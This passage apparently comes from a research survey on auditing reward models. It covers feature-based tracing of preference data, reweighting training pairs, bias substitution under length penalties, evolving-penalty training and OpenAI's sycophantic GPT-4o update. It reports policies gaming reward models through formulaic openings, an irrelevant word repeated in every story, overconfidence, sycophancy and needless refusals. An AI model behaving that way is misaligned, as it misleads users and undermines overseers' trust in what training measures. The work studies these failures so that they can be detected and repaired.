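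The silhouette score measures separation and is near 0 when two groups overlap and near 1 when they form distinct clusters. Mapping the solutions with all 16,384 features gave a score of 0.005, while using only the features that best separated the groups gave 0.79. One of the selected features responded to symbolic mathematics and another to words such as "think", "formula" and "remember". These results alone do not show that the SAE had found the components of good reasoning, though they could easily be read that way.

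The researchers then ran three controls. The simplest, a classifier given only the words of the solutions, separated the groups with an AUC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out solutions. The next used three structural cues (length, whether the reasoning section had an end marker, and whether there was a boxed answer) and reached an AUC of 0.70. A boxed answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions but only 69% of the low-reward ones, many of which had apparently stopped before the end.

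For the last control, they ran the same analysis with an existing SAE that had not been trained on these solutions. None of its features passed the selection threshold, and even its 50 most different features gave a silhouette score of only 0.02. The score of 0.79 had come from training an SAE and choosing its features on the same solutions used to measure the separation.

Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether a solution is complete. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence against the original explanation. The AUC is 0.70 ± 0.20. The word-based classifier still reached 0.83 after they removed digits and words related to the final answer, so the groups may also differ in topic or difficulty. The study was a single run, with an SAE trained for only 500 steps.

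The controls take little enough effort to use in any audit of this kind. Before giving a feature a name such as "reasoning", an auditor can check whether word counts or length separate the same texts, and can select features on one half of the data and measure them on the other. Holding the suspected confound fixed also helps, here by comparing complete correct solutions with complete wrong ones. *SteerRM* did the equivalent by keeping the words the same in both versions of an answer. *Causal Reward Adjustment* compared steps that could differ in length, topic and correctness, and doesn't report whether simple cues would have separated them as well.

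SARM's "calculations" feature could be tested by deleting the boxed answer from correct solutions and adding one to unfinished wrong ones. If the feature's activation fell when the box was deleted and rose when one was added, the reward model would be rewarding the appearance of a finished solution.

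## Tracing a reward model's biases to its preference data

Reward models learn their proxies from preference pairs, so an auditor can also look for the pairs that caused a bias. The auditor can then relabel those pairs, remove them or give them less weight before the model is retrained. Some methods for finding the pairs start from the texts, and others from a trained reward model.

### What annotators preferred

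*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs to describe the preferences in seven datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. The researchers turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and trained an SAE on the difference between the two embeddings in each pair. Each feature therefore describes a way the answers differ, such as one using emoji. Each dataset had its own SAE with only 32 features, about four of which were active on a typical pair. GPT-5 described each feature from five examples, and the researchers kept a description only if a second model could use it to predict the feature on new pairs.

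They then estimated how each feature relates to the annotators' choices:

P(A over B) = σ(a + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and a, β and γ are fitted constants. Including ℓ separates the feature's effect from that of length. The table shows some of the results as changes in how often an answer wins.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in points |
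|---|---|---|
| LMArena (public votes on chatbots) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists or bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM (conversations about values) | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment (also about values) | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
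| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

Developers often mix such datasets, but these conflict over refusals. When the LMArena refusal feature was strongly active, one answer had usually correctly refused a toxic request, while the other often contained unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which presents a toolkit for measuring the traits that preference data encourages, also found that arena votes did little to encourage less harmful answers.

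The result for sustainability shows how a proxy can arise even if no annotator holds the preference it suggests. Three quarters of the Community Alignment annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain their dislike of the topic. The examples suggest that they disliked it because it was irrelevant to the prompts, but a reward model could still learn to penalise it where it is relevant. Similarly, the dislike of uncertainty in HH-RLHF could teach a reward model a penalty for hedging like the one Fein and colleagues found.

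Movva and colleagues can't tell whether these features caused the annotators' choices, but a reward model can learn the correlation either way. The features also leave much unexplained, predicting choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a trained reward model. The researchers had removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, so the results provide little evidence of how annotators weigh style against correctness.

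A small reward model trained on the original LMArena votes scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%. To repair the data, the chosen and rejected answers were swapped in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. Training on the repaired data raised the score to 46.2%, with no clear change in accuracy on other subjects.

This shows that relabelling a few pairs can change what a reward model learns. It doesn't show how much of the original fault came from those pairs, because each swap removes an example against refusals and adds one in their favour. Deleting the pairs would separate the two effects.

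### Ranking pairs by features inside the reward model

*SAFER*, the method by Li and colleagues mentioned earlier, looks for influential pairs using a reward model's own activations. The researchers trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs concerned with safety, then trained SAEs on their activations. For each feature i, they added up its activity over all the chosen answers (hᵢ⁺) and all the rejected ones (hᵢ⁻), and computed

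sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C)

The constant C keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated how relevant the features with the largest positive or negative scores were to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the top rating. They treated features that were more active in chosen answers as safe and the others as unsafe. For each answer, they subtracted the activity of the unsafe features from that of the safe ones and divided by the answer's length. A pair's score is the chosen answer's result minus the rejected answer's.

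A low score may indicate a wrong label. Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs raised the smaller model's safety accuracy on RewardBench from 92.3% to 94.2%, and the larger model's from 94.9% to 96.5%. Removing a random 4% gave 93.0% and 94.3%. The advantage is small and depends on the settings. When the researchers used a different layer or half as many features, some removals left the smaller model less accurate than before.

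Corrupting the data had a much larger effect. Reversing the labels of a few of the highest-scoring pairs harmed safety far more than reversing the same number of randomly chosen pairs, while accuracy on general chat hardly changed. So the ranking does find pairs that matter for safety.

The score is less reliable at finding bad labels. In one pair with a negative score, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story. The chosen answer explains how to create tension and the rejected one refuses to help with poisoning, so the label is clearly right. The score seems to count refusal language as a sign of safety, as some guard models do. Removing low-scoring pairs could therefore delete the examples that discourage needless refusals.

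### From a benchmark back to the data

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues worked backward from a reward model's test results to its training data without naming a feature. Their model, introduced earlier, is based on Gemma 2 9B and scored 87.6% on RM-Bench's Easy split and 42.4% on Hard. For each of its 74,508 training pairs, they estimated how giving the pair more weight would change the model's loss on each split. The loss is lower when the model confidently prefers the right answers.

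Retraining the model once for each pair would take far too long. The researchers instead used gradient descent with added noise to sample slightly altered copies of the trained model, all of which still fitted the training data well. They then checked whether the copies with a lower loss on a given pair tended to have a higher or lower loss on each split. The susceptibility of split i to pair j is

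χᵢⱼ = −Cov(φᵢ, ℓⱼ − L)

Here φᵢ is the loss on the split, ℓⱼ is the loss on the pair, and L is the average loss on the training data. Cov is the covariance across the copies, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together.

Suppose there are only two copies:

| | Loss on pair j, relative to the training average | Loss on Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | −0.1 | 1.2 |
| Copy 2 | +0.1 | 1.0 |

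The covariance is −0.01, so the susceptibility is +0.01. A positive susceptibility means that giving the pair more weight would raise the loss on Hard, because it favours models like copy 1, which fit the pair better but do worse on that split.

The susceptibilities form a matrix χ with one row per split and one column per pair. Multiplying χ by a set of small changes to the pairs' weights predicts, up to a constant, how the three losses will change. Wang and colleagues solved the reverse problem. Their target, (2, −1, −2), asks for a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard. Many sets of weights would satisfy these three conditions, and the pseudo-inverse χ⁺ gives the one that changes the weights least overall:

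ρⱼ = 1 + α (χ⁺ × target)ⱼ

The new weight of pair j is ρⱼ, and α sets the strength of the change. About 5.3% of the weights were negative. For those pairs, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers and used the weight's absolute value. They then trained a new reward model on the weighted data. The predictions hold only for small changes, and these changes were large, so the theory suggests a direction but doesn't guarantee the result.

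### A repair or a shift of preference

Averaged over five training runs, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 66.9% to 66.4%. The gain on Hard is close to the 13.2 points SteerRM achieved on another reward model when its features also came from RM-Bench.

As with SteerRM, a real repair should lower Easy accuracy and bring the three splits closer together. Accuracy ended at 73.6% on Easy, 69.1% on Normal and 56.6% on Hard, so on average the bias shrank without reversing. Normal accuracy was 70.6% before the repair, so the model did not become better at judging content.

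However, the results behind the average differ greatly by subject. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on Easy, then on Hard. The last column is for a second version, which has a separate target for each subject and split.

| Subject | Original | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5%, 29.9% | 65.5%, 65.9% | 88.5%, 42.0% |
| Code | 73.0%, 29.1% | 73.2%, 29.4% | 70.9%, 31.2% |
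| Maths | 88.7%, 21.4% | 77.3%, 35.2% | 71.5%, 44.1% |
| Harmful prompts | 99.1%, 96.9% | 92.8%, 99.8% | 98.3%, 97.7% |
| Harmless prompts that sound harmful | 96.3%, 74.9% | 52.2%, 89.1% | 94.6%, 84.7% |

With three targets, the bias disappeared on average in chat, stayed the same in code and reversed on harmless prompts that sound harmful. Even in chat, Easy and Hard were both about nine points below Normal, so style probably still decided some comparisons, in one direction or the other.

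The weights acted mainly on length. Pairs in which the chosen answer was much longer tended to be down-weighted, with a correlation of −0.23. Among pairs of similar length, headings and lists had almost no relation to the weights, although RM-Bench also tests formatting.

As a control, the researchers tried weights based on length alone. In a single run, accuracy fell to 46.3% on Easy, rose to 72.0% on Hard, and fell by 9.4 points on RewardBench 2. The susceptibility-based weights therefore did better than this crude length penalty. But the control responded to length much more steeply than the original weights did, so it was likely to overshoot, and a milder version might have done better.

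The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the targets and to measure the result, so RewardBench 2 is the more independent check. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 77.4% to 76.0%. It is not fully independent either, because the researchers also consulted it when choosing the targets.

### The pairs behind a side effect

Each weight belongs to one training pair, so Wang and colleagues could search the pairs for the cause of the reversal on harmless prompts. They suspected that the new weights had suppressed pairs in which a full answer to a harmless prompt rightly beats a shorter refusal, so they searched for refusals by their wording.

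| Training pairs | Number | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 74,508 | 0.97 |
| Chosen answer over twice as long, rejected answer not a refusal | 10,153 | 0.56 |
| Chosen answer over twice as long, only the rejected answer a refusal | 2,112 | 0.27 |

Length explains about 60% of the reduction in the last group, and the rest is specific to refusals. The weight was negative for 27% of the pairs in that group, so training on them taught the model to prefer the refusal. Almost all of these pairs came from harmless prompts in WildGuard's data.

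To test this explanation, the researchers reset the weights of the 2,112 pairs to 1 and trained again. Easy accuracy on the harmless prompts now fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1, and the overall gain on Hard was still 14.6 points. Down-weighting fewer than 3% of the pairs had therefore caused about two thirds of the drop in Easy accuracy. The paper doesn't report a control that resets an equal number of other down-weighted pairs, which would have been useful.

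The experiment explains a side effect of the repair but not the original preference for length. That preference may come from many pairs that each contribute a little, since the weights formed a smooth bell-shaped distribution with no small group of pairs standing out.

Setting fifteen targets also prevented most of the side effect. Easy accuracy on the harmless prompts fell by only 1.7 points, and overall accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 66.9% to 68.6%. But RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 4.3 points, three times as much as with three targets. The more detailed targets may have fitted the weights more closely to RM-Bench.

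The fifteen-target weights passed one informal check. The training data includes OffsetBias, a collection built to counter style bias, and its pairs gained weight on average even though the calculation didn't use the pairs' sources. Another collection, Magpie Ultra, lost weight despite containing apparently sensible pairs. Its pairs helped the model on most of RM-Bench but tended to help most on Easy, which lowered their weights. A low weight therefore doesn't mean a pair is mislabelled.

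### Using the weights on other models

Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, so it matters whether the same weights work for other models. Wang and colleagues trained three more reward models with the three-target weights from Gemma 2 9B. Each cell gives accuracy after ordinary training, then after training with the weights.

| Base model | Easy | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
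|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 85.8%, 68.1% | 41.5%, 57.6% | 71.5%, 68.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 87.7%, 71.7% | 44.3%, 57.9% | 79.4%, 77.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2%, 84.2% | 46.6%, 49.4% | 77.9%, 77.3% |

The weights worked about as well on the other Gemma models as on the original, but the gain on Llama was small and uncertain, even though Llama had learned a similar bias from the same pairs. The weights therefore seem to depend partly on how Gemma learns, and a list of harmful pairs found with one model may not apply to another.

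### Patterns in the data that a model may not use

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches a dataset for proxies automatically. GPT-4o reads examples without their labels and writes short programs that check for surface patterns, such as text longer than a certain number of words. The method keeps a pattern if it is associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. It measures the strength of the association with an odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

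They applied this search to RewardBench 2, the benchmark used to check both the LMArena relabelling and the Gemma reweighting. In the safety subset, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 and predicted the label every time. In the Focus subset, nine of the ten strongest patterns did not depend on particular words, and most concerned the length and formatting of rejected answers. Headings were predictive for factual questions, and a teacherly opening for maths. None of the 95 candidate patterns survived for precise instruction-following.

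The paper describes these patterns as known reward-model biases, but its analysis did not involve a reward model. RewardBench 2 is also a test set, so the patterns show which proxies would earn a high score on it, not which ones reward models have learned. A reward model that gave high scores to any apologetic refusal could do well on the safety part. Some of the improvement from relabelling LMArena votes may therefore reflect a general preference for refusals rather than better judgement of harm.

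Ravuru and Srivastava add a causal test for text classifiers. They use counterfactual pairs, in which GPT-4o rewrites a text to remove the pattern but keep the correct label. On a large set of public comments labelled for toxicity, six of the ten selected patterns included names of groups, which Dixon and colleagues had needed to list by hand. When these patterns were removed, the probability of toxicity predicted by one version of the language model BERT fell by 43 to 52 points. The rewrites could remove several patterns at once, so these figures may overstate the effect of each pattern.

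In the same test on film reviews, removing sentiment words such as "excellent" and "terrible" did not significantly change BERT's predictions for any of the 13 patterns tested, although these words predicted the labels well, with average odds ratios of about 5. Reviews usually contain other signs of the writer's opinion, so BERT may use these words without depending on any one group of them.

Models trained on the same data can also use different patterns. In a task about whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, the causal test confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT and six for a related model, RoBERTa. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, was not confirmed for either model, though with only 27 rewritten examples the test could easily have missed an effect. The models differed most clearly on three patterns involving words such as "no" and "never". Removing them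 lowered BERT's probability of a contradiction by about 7 to 10 points but had no clear effect on RoBERTa. A search of the data alone would have produced the same ten patterns for both models.

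## What happens to the trained model after one bias is removed

Developers repair a reward model to train a better policy with it, but researchers tested most of the repairs described so far only on the reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution*, by Lamparth and colleagues, argues that such tests can miss a serious side effect. When a policy can no longer earn reward through one bias, training may push it further toward another, which the paper calls bias substitution.

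### A length penalty during training

To demonstrate the effect, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with GRPO, the method used to test *BiasReducer*. GRPO reinforces answers that score above their group's average.

Each group had four answers, and the rewards came from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had edited. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens in an answer:

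reward = R(y) − λ × (number of tokens in y) / 100

They trained four policies with different random seeds at each of three strengths: 0, 4 and 8.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
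| Average confidence stated on the open questions | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

With the strongest penalty, the policy wrote shorter answers and did much worse on open questions, yet stated slightly more confidence. Its confidence also predicted correctness less well, as measured by AUC. The multiple-choice test would not have detected any of these changes. Training without the penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the change. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy abandoned a correct answer, did not clearly change.

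The policy became more overconfident mainly because it was wrong more often. The gap between its average confidence and its accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and 15 of those points came from lower accuracy. The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the final accuracy runs from 29% to 52%.

Training without a penalty had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens. A λ of 4 roughly cancelled this, and the changes in accuracy and confidence at that strength were at or near the limit of what four seeds could detect. The clearest harm came at a λ of 8, which overcorrected and made answers shorter than they had been before training.

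Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the policy saved words by dropping hedges, which reward models tend to penalise anyway. This would explain the higher confidence better than it explains the wrong answers. They did not test whether the rewards depended more on stated confidence after the penalty, or whether the policy declined to answer more often. The experiment used only one base model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

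Miao and colleagues (2025) provide similar but weaker evidence. They trained three larger models with the same kind of length penalty. Quality still declined late in training, and the policies began to refuse requests out of excessive caution. They showed this with examples and did not measure it against policies trained without the penalty.

### Why the repaired reward passes its audit

The paper's theory begins with a way to measure a bias. Suppose an auditor has a set of answers and has measured several features φ of each one, such as its length and how confident it sounds. The auditor then finds the weighted sum of features that best predicts the reward:

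R ≈ g₁φ₁ + g₂φ₂ + … + g_Kφ_K

The weights minimise the average squared error, as in ordinary regression. Lamparth and colleagues call gᵢ the linear reliance of the reward on feature i. It describes a correlation and can change with the set of answers, unlike a measurement from counterfactual pairs.

If φ₁ is length, the simplest repair subtracts its contribution:

R′ = R − g₁φ₁

Repeating the regression on the same answers now gives length a weight of exactly 0 and leaves the other weights unchanged. This follows from the arithmetic of regression and would happen with any reward model. If an auditor estimates a bias from a set of answers, subtracts it and checks the same answers, the repair will always appear to have worked.

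The trained policy, however, writes different answers. *IR³* starts from a formula in which ideal training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(R′/β), up to a constant, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original policy.

Training makes answers with a high R′ more common, along with any other features those answers tend to have. These features depend on how the original policy writes, but the auditor's set of answers may come from a different source.

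### An example with length and confidence

Suppose a reward model adds up three features, but only correctness matters:

R = length + confidence + correctness

Each feature is measured in standard deviations from the original policy's average. In that policy's answers, length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence, because longer answers hedge more. Length has a correlation of +0.3 with correctness, and confidence is uncorrelated with correctness.

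If the features follow a normal distribution and β is 1, training moves the average of each feature j by

shift in j = Σ (correlation of j with k) × (weight of k in the reward)

where the sum covers all three features k, including j itself.

| Reward | Shift in length | Shift in confidence | Shift in correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | −0.5 + 1 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.3 + 0 + 1 = 1.3 |
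| Length removed | −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2 | 1 + 0 = 1.0 | 0 + 1 = 1.0 |

Removing the reward for length stops the policy from writing longer answers, but it doubles the shift toward confidence and makes the answers less correct. The reward for confidence has the same weight as before, but the reward for length had partly offset it by favouring longer answers, which hedged more and were more often right.

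The same repair has different effects when the correlations are different. The table covers the paper's main types of outcome and shows how a policy trained on the repaired reward differs from one trained on the original.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful repair |
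| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

Bias substitution also includes cases where another bias changes and quality stays the same. According to the paper, the outcome can also depend on the answers used to estimate the bias. A repair based on human preferences may succeed where one based on an AI judge's preferences fails.

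### What a fixed test set can establish

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. They construct four cases, much like the first four rows of the table, that have the same reward model, repair and test answers and differ only in the original policy. Any score based on those answers is therefore the same in all four cases, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. This limit applies to accuracy on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, and adding more answers or features to such a test would not remove it.

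The theorem shows that such cases exist, but it doesn't show that they are common. In practice, reward-model benchmarks partly predict how well policies perform. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise, used each one to optimise a policy, and scored the policies with the other reward models. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with the policies' scores of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, a reinforcement learning method.

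The proof also requires the test answers to come from a source other than the original policy. An auditor who samples from the original policy and knows β can weight each answer by exp(R′/β) to estimate what the trained policy would write. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the original policy rarely produces.

The paper's definition of substitution is broader than the name suggests, because it includes any increase or decrease in another spurious feature. In the proof's substitution case, the second spurious feature becomes less common after the repair. Reversing the sign of one correlation, as in the table above, gives a case that fits the name, so the theorem still holds. But under these definitions, a repair that weakens two biases and leaves quality unchanged also counts as bias substitution.

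According to a second theorem, the auditor can identify the outcome of a repair by training one policy on the original reward and another on the repaired one, then comparing their true quality and the average of every spurious feature. The theorem follows almost directly because these quantities define the outcomes. The test is difficult in practice because the auditor needs a trustworthy measure of quality and a complete list of spurious features. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using two unrelated starting policies. They acknowledge that a repair could pass the test and still have strengthened a bias nobody measured.

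### Thirty published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues then looked for this evidence in 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference learning, and none of the papers reported all of it. This doesn't mean that none of the repairs worked. The 30 fall into three groups:

- **Quality fell in at least one setting:** 5 methods.
- **Quality rose, but the researchers did not track enough other biases:** 12 methods.
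- **The evidence did not isolate the repair's effect on a policy's quality:** 13 methods. These include the reweighted training pairs from *Patterning in Practice*, which its researchers tested only on reward models.

In one failed attempt, Singhal and colleagues balanced their training data so that longer answers did not win more often than shorter ones. On one dataset, this lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On another dataset, the correlation hardly changed, and a judge preferred the resulting policy to the ordinary one only 44% of the time.

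Two of the other failures appeared only in Lamparth and colleagues' own best-of-N tests. Projecting out the length direction made AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices worse, though it improved those of the other four reward models. Subtracting the overall relationship between length and reward made the choices of two of the five reward models slightly worse, with judges preferring the new choices to the originals 48.2% and 48.7% of the time.

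The gains in the second group can be large. Liu and colleagues (2025) paired prompts with answers written for other prompts, to teach a reward model to ignore features unrelated to the prompt. The trained policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. Kim and colleagues (2026) added counterfactual pairs to a reward model's training data and raised the win rate from 19.0% to 37.2%. Shen and colleagues (2023) used a small extra model to absorb the length bias during training, then discarded it. Human judges preferred the resulting policy 57% of the time.

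Few of these studies looked for other biases in the policy. Liu and colleagues tracked only length, which their method was meant to correct, and Umer and colleagues (2026) also tracked only length. Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tracked length and refusals. Their repair of the reward model raised the win rate from 52.4% to 59.9% and made the policy's answers slightly shorter. In a separate best-of-N test, the repaired reward model chose refusals of harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than the original. This could be a small case of one bias growing as others shrink, but the paper gives no margin of error.

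No study in the survey measured the policy's confidence, the feature that changed in the GRPO experiment. *BiasReducer*, which the survey doesn't include, comes closer to the recommended test because it tracked both verbosity and sycophancy in trained policies, though not confidence.

Penalising length might also favour sycophantic responses. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were on average 125 characters shorter than those that did not. But when the models gave a separate one-word verdict on who was at fault, siding with the person had no reliable association with response length.

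### Retraining a reward model on the faults a policy found

If training exposes new biases, developers could add examples of them to the preference data and retrain the reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a model that acts as a mental health counsellor. Most of the researchers work at Sword Health, a healthcare company, and their reward model for this task was trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists.

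In the first training run, a policy trained against the original reward model for 200 steps. Its reward kept rising, but its score on MindEval, a benchmark of conversations with simulated patients, rose and then fell. By the end, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay", up from almost none. This opening is harmless in a single reply but sounds mechanical when a counsellor uses it in most of them.

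In a separate run, a language model read the policy's replies during training and described 20 undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, such as asking several questions at once or explaining unasked why an exercise works. Baldo and colleagues used these descriptions to build about 15,000 new preference pairs. In each pair, the preferred reply had none of the habits and a high score from the original reward model, while the rejected reply had at least one habit. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original ones and trained a new reward model.

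The new reward model was 78.6% accurate on test pairs, compared with 78.5% for the old one. As before, when a policy was trained against it, the reward rose, while the MindEval score rose and then fell. The language model found 15 undesirable habits this time, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from the earlier ones.

The two lists overlap more than that description suggests. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears on both, and at least five other habits on the new list closely match earlier ones, including offering a menu of options and repeating what the user has just said. Retraining seems to have left some of the old habits in place. The paper doesn't report how often the policy showed each of the original 20 habits after retraining, so it is unclear how many the new pairs corrected.

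Some of the other habits look new. One is closing a conversation with a curt reply such as "Night.", whereas many of the original habits made replies too long. This could be bias substitution, because the new pairs may have trained the reward model to score short replies higher. The researchers' choice of preferred replies may also have limited the repair, because those replies had all scored well under the original reward model and the new pairs would therefore tend to preserve any bias not on the list.

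### Adding penalties during training

Baldo and colleagues propose leaving the reward model alone and correcting the reward as training proceeds. In their method, Dynalize, a language model looks at 32 of the policy's recent answers every five steps, along with their scores. It looks for bad habits among the answers that scored above their group's average, since those are the ones that training reinforces, and can add one habit to a list of penalties. A smaller model checks every new answer against the list. The reward becomes

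reward = R(y) − 0.5 × (number of listed habits found in y)

The method removes a penalty from its list when no sampled answer in a step shows the habit. The researchers also tested the method on short stories, using a public reward model trained on human preferences. The table shows each benchmark's highest score during training and its average over roughly the last 50 of the 200 steps.

| Task and benchmark | Training | Highest score | Late average | Late reward-model score |
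|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (MindEval, 1 to 6) | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling (MindEval, 1 to 6) | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories (EQ-Bench, 0 to 100) | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories (EQ-Bench, 0 to 100) | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

In both tasks, the penalties lowered the reward model's score but improved the benchmark results. Without them, the writing policy came to use the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt. The reward model never scored the policy's private reasoning, but the share of reasoning texts that named the internet forum the prompts came from still grew from 1% to 59%.

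In counselling, the model improved most on the part of MindEval that judges whether replies sound natural and not formulaic, gaining 1.14 points. It gained 0.19 to 0.35 points on the other four parts. The penalties mostly target formulaic replies, so the largest gain is less surprising than the others. The same language model wrote the penalties and judged the benchmark, but two other judges found similar gains. The paper doesn't compare the method with a fixed list of penalties written before training, so it's unclear how much updating the penalties during training adds.

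Dynalize is close to the monitoring that Lamparth and colleagues recommend, because it checks the policy's own answers for new biases. But it did not prevent new biases, and in the counselling run the language model was still adding penalties at step 187, although it may have been detecting older biases late. The method also penalises a bias only after it has spread. Replies beginning with "Okay" became more common, just as they had without penalties, until a penalty explicitly covered them.

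The method doesn't use interpretability, since the language model reads only the policy's text and scores. Baldo and colleagues suggest that future work could look for signs of reward hacking in a policy's activations before they show up in its answers.

### The sycophantic update to ChatGPT

A change to a reward can also strengthen a bias in a deployed product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

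Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and that the changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". OpenAI was adding a signal rather than removing a bias, but as in the example with length and confidence, one part of the reward had apparently been limiting the effects of another.

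Users' complaints revealed the fault. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's own evaluations had missed it. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had asked them to focus on tone and style and had not mentioned sycophancy. The company went ahead with the release because users had responded well to the new version in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. Those tests, much like the new reward signal, measured users' immediate approval, so they were unlikely to reveal that the model was sycophantic.

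Interpretability therefore wasn't how this fault was found. It played a larger part in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6's replies in the wrong language, though the suspected cause there was a set of fine-tuning examples rather than a reward model.
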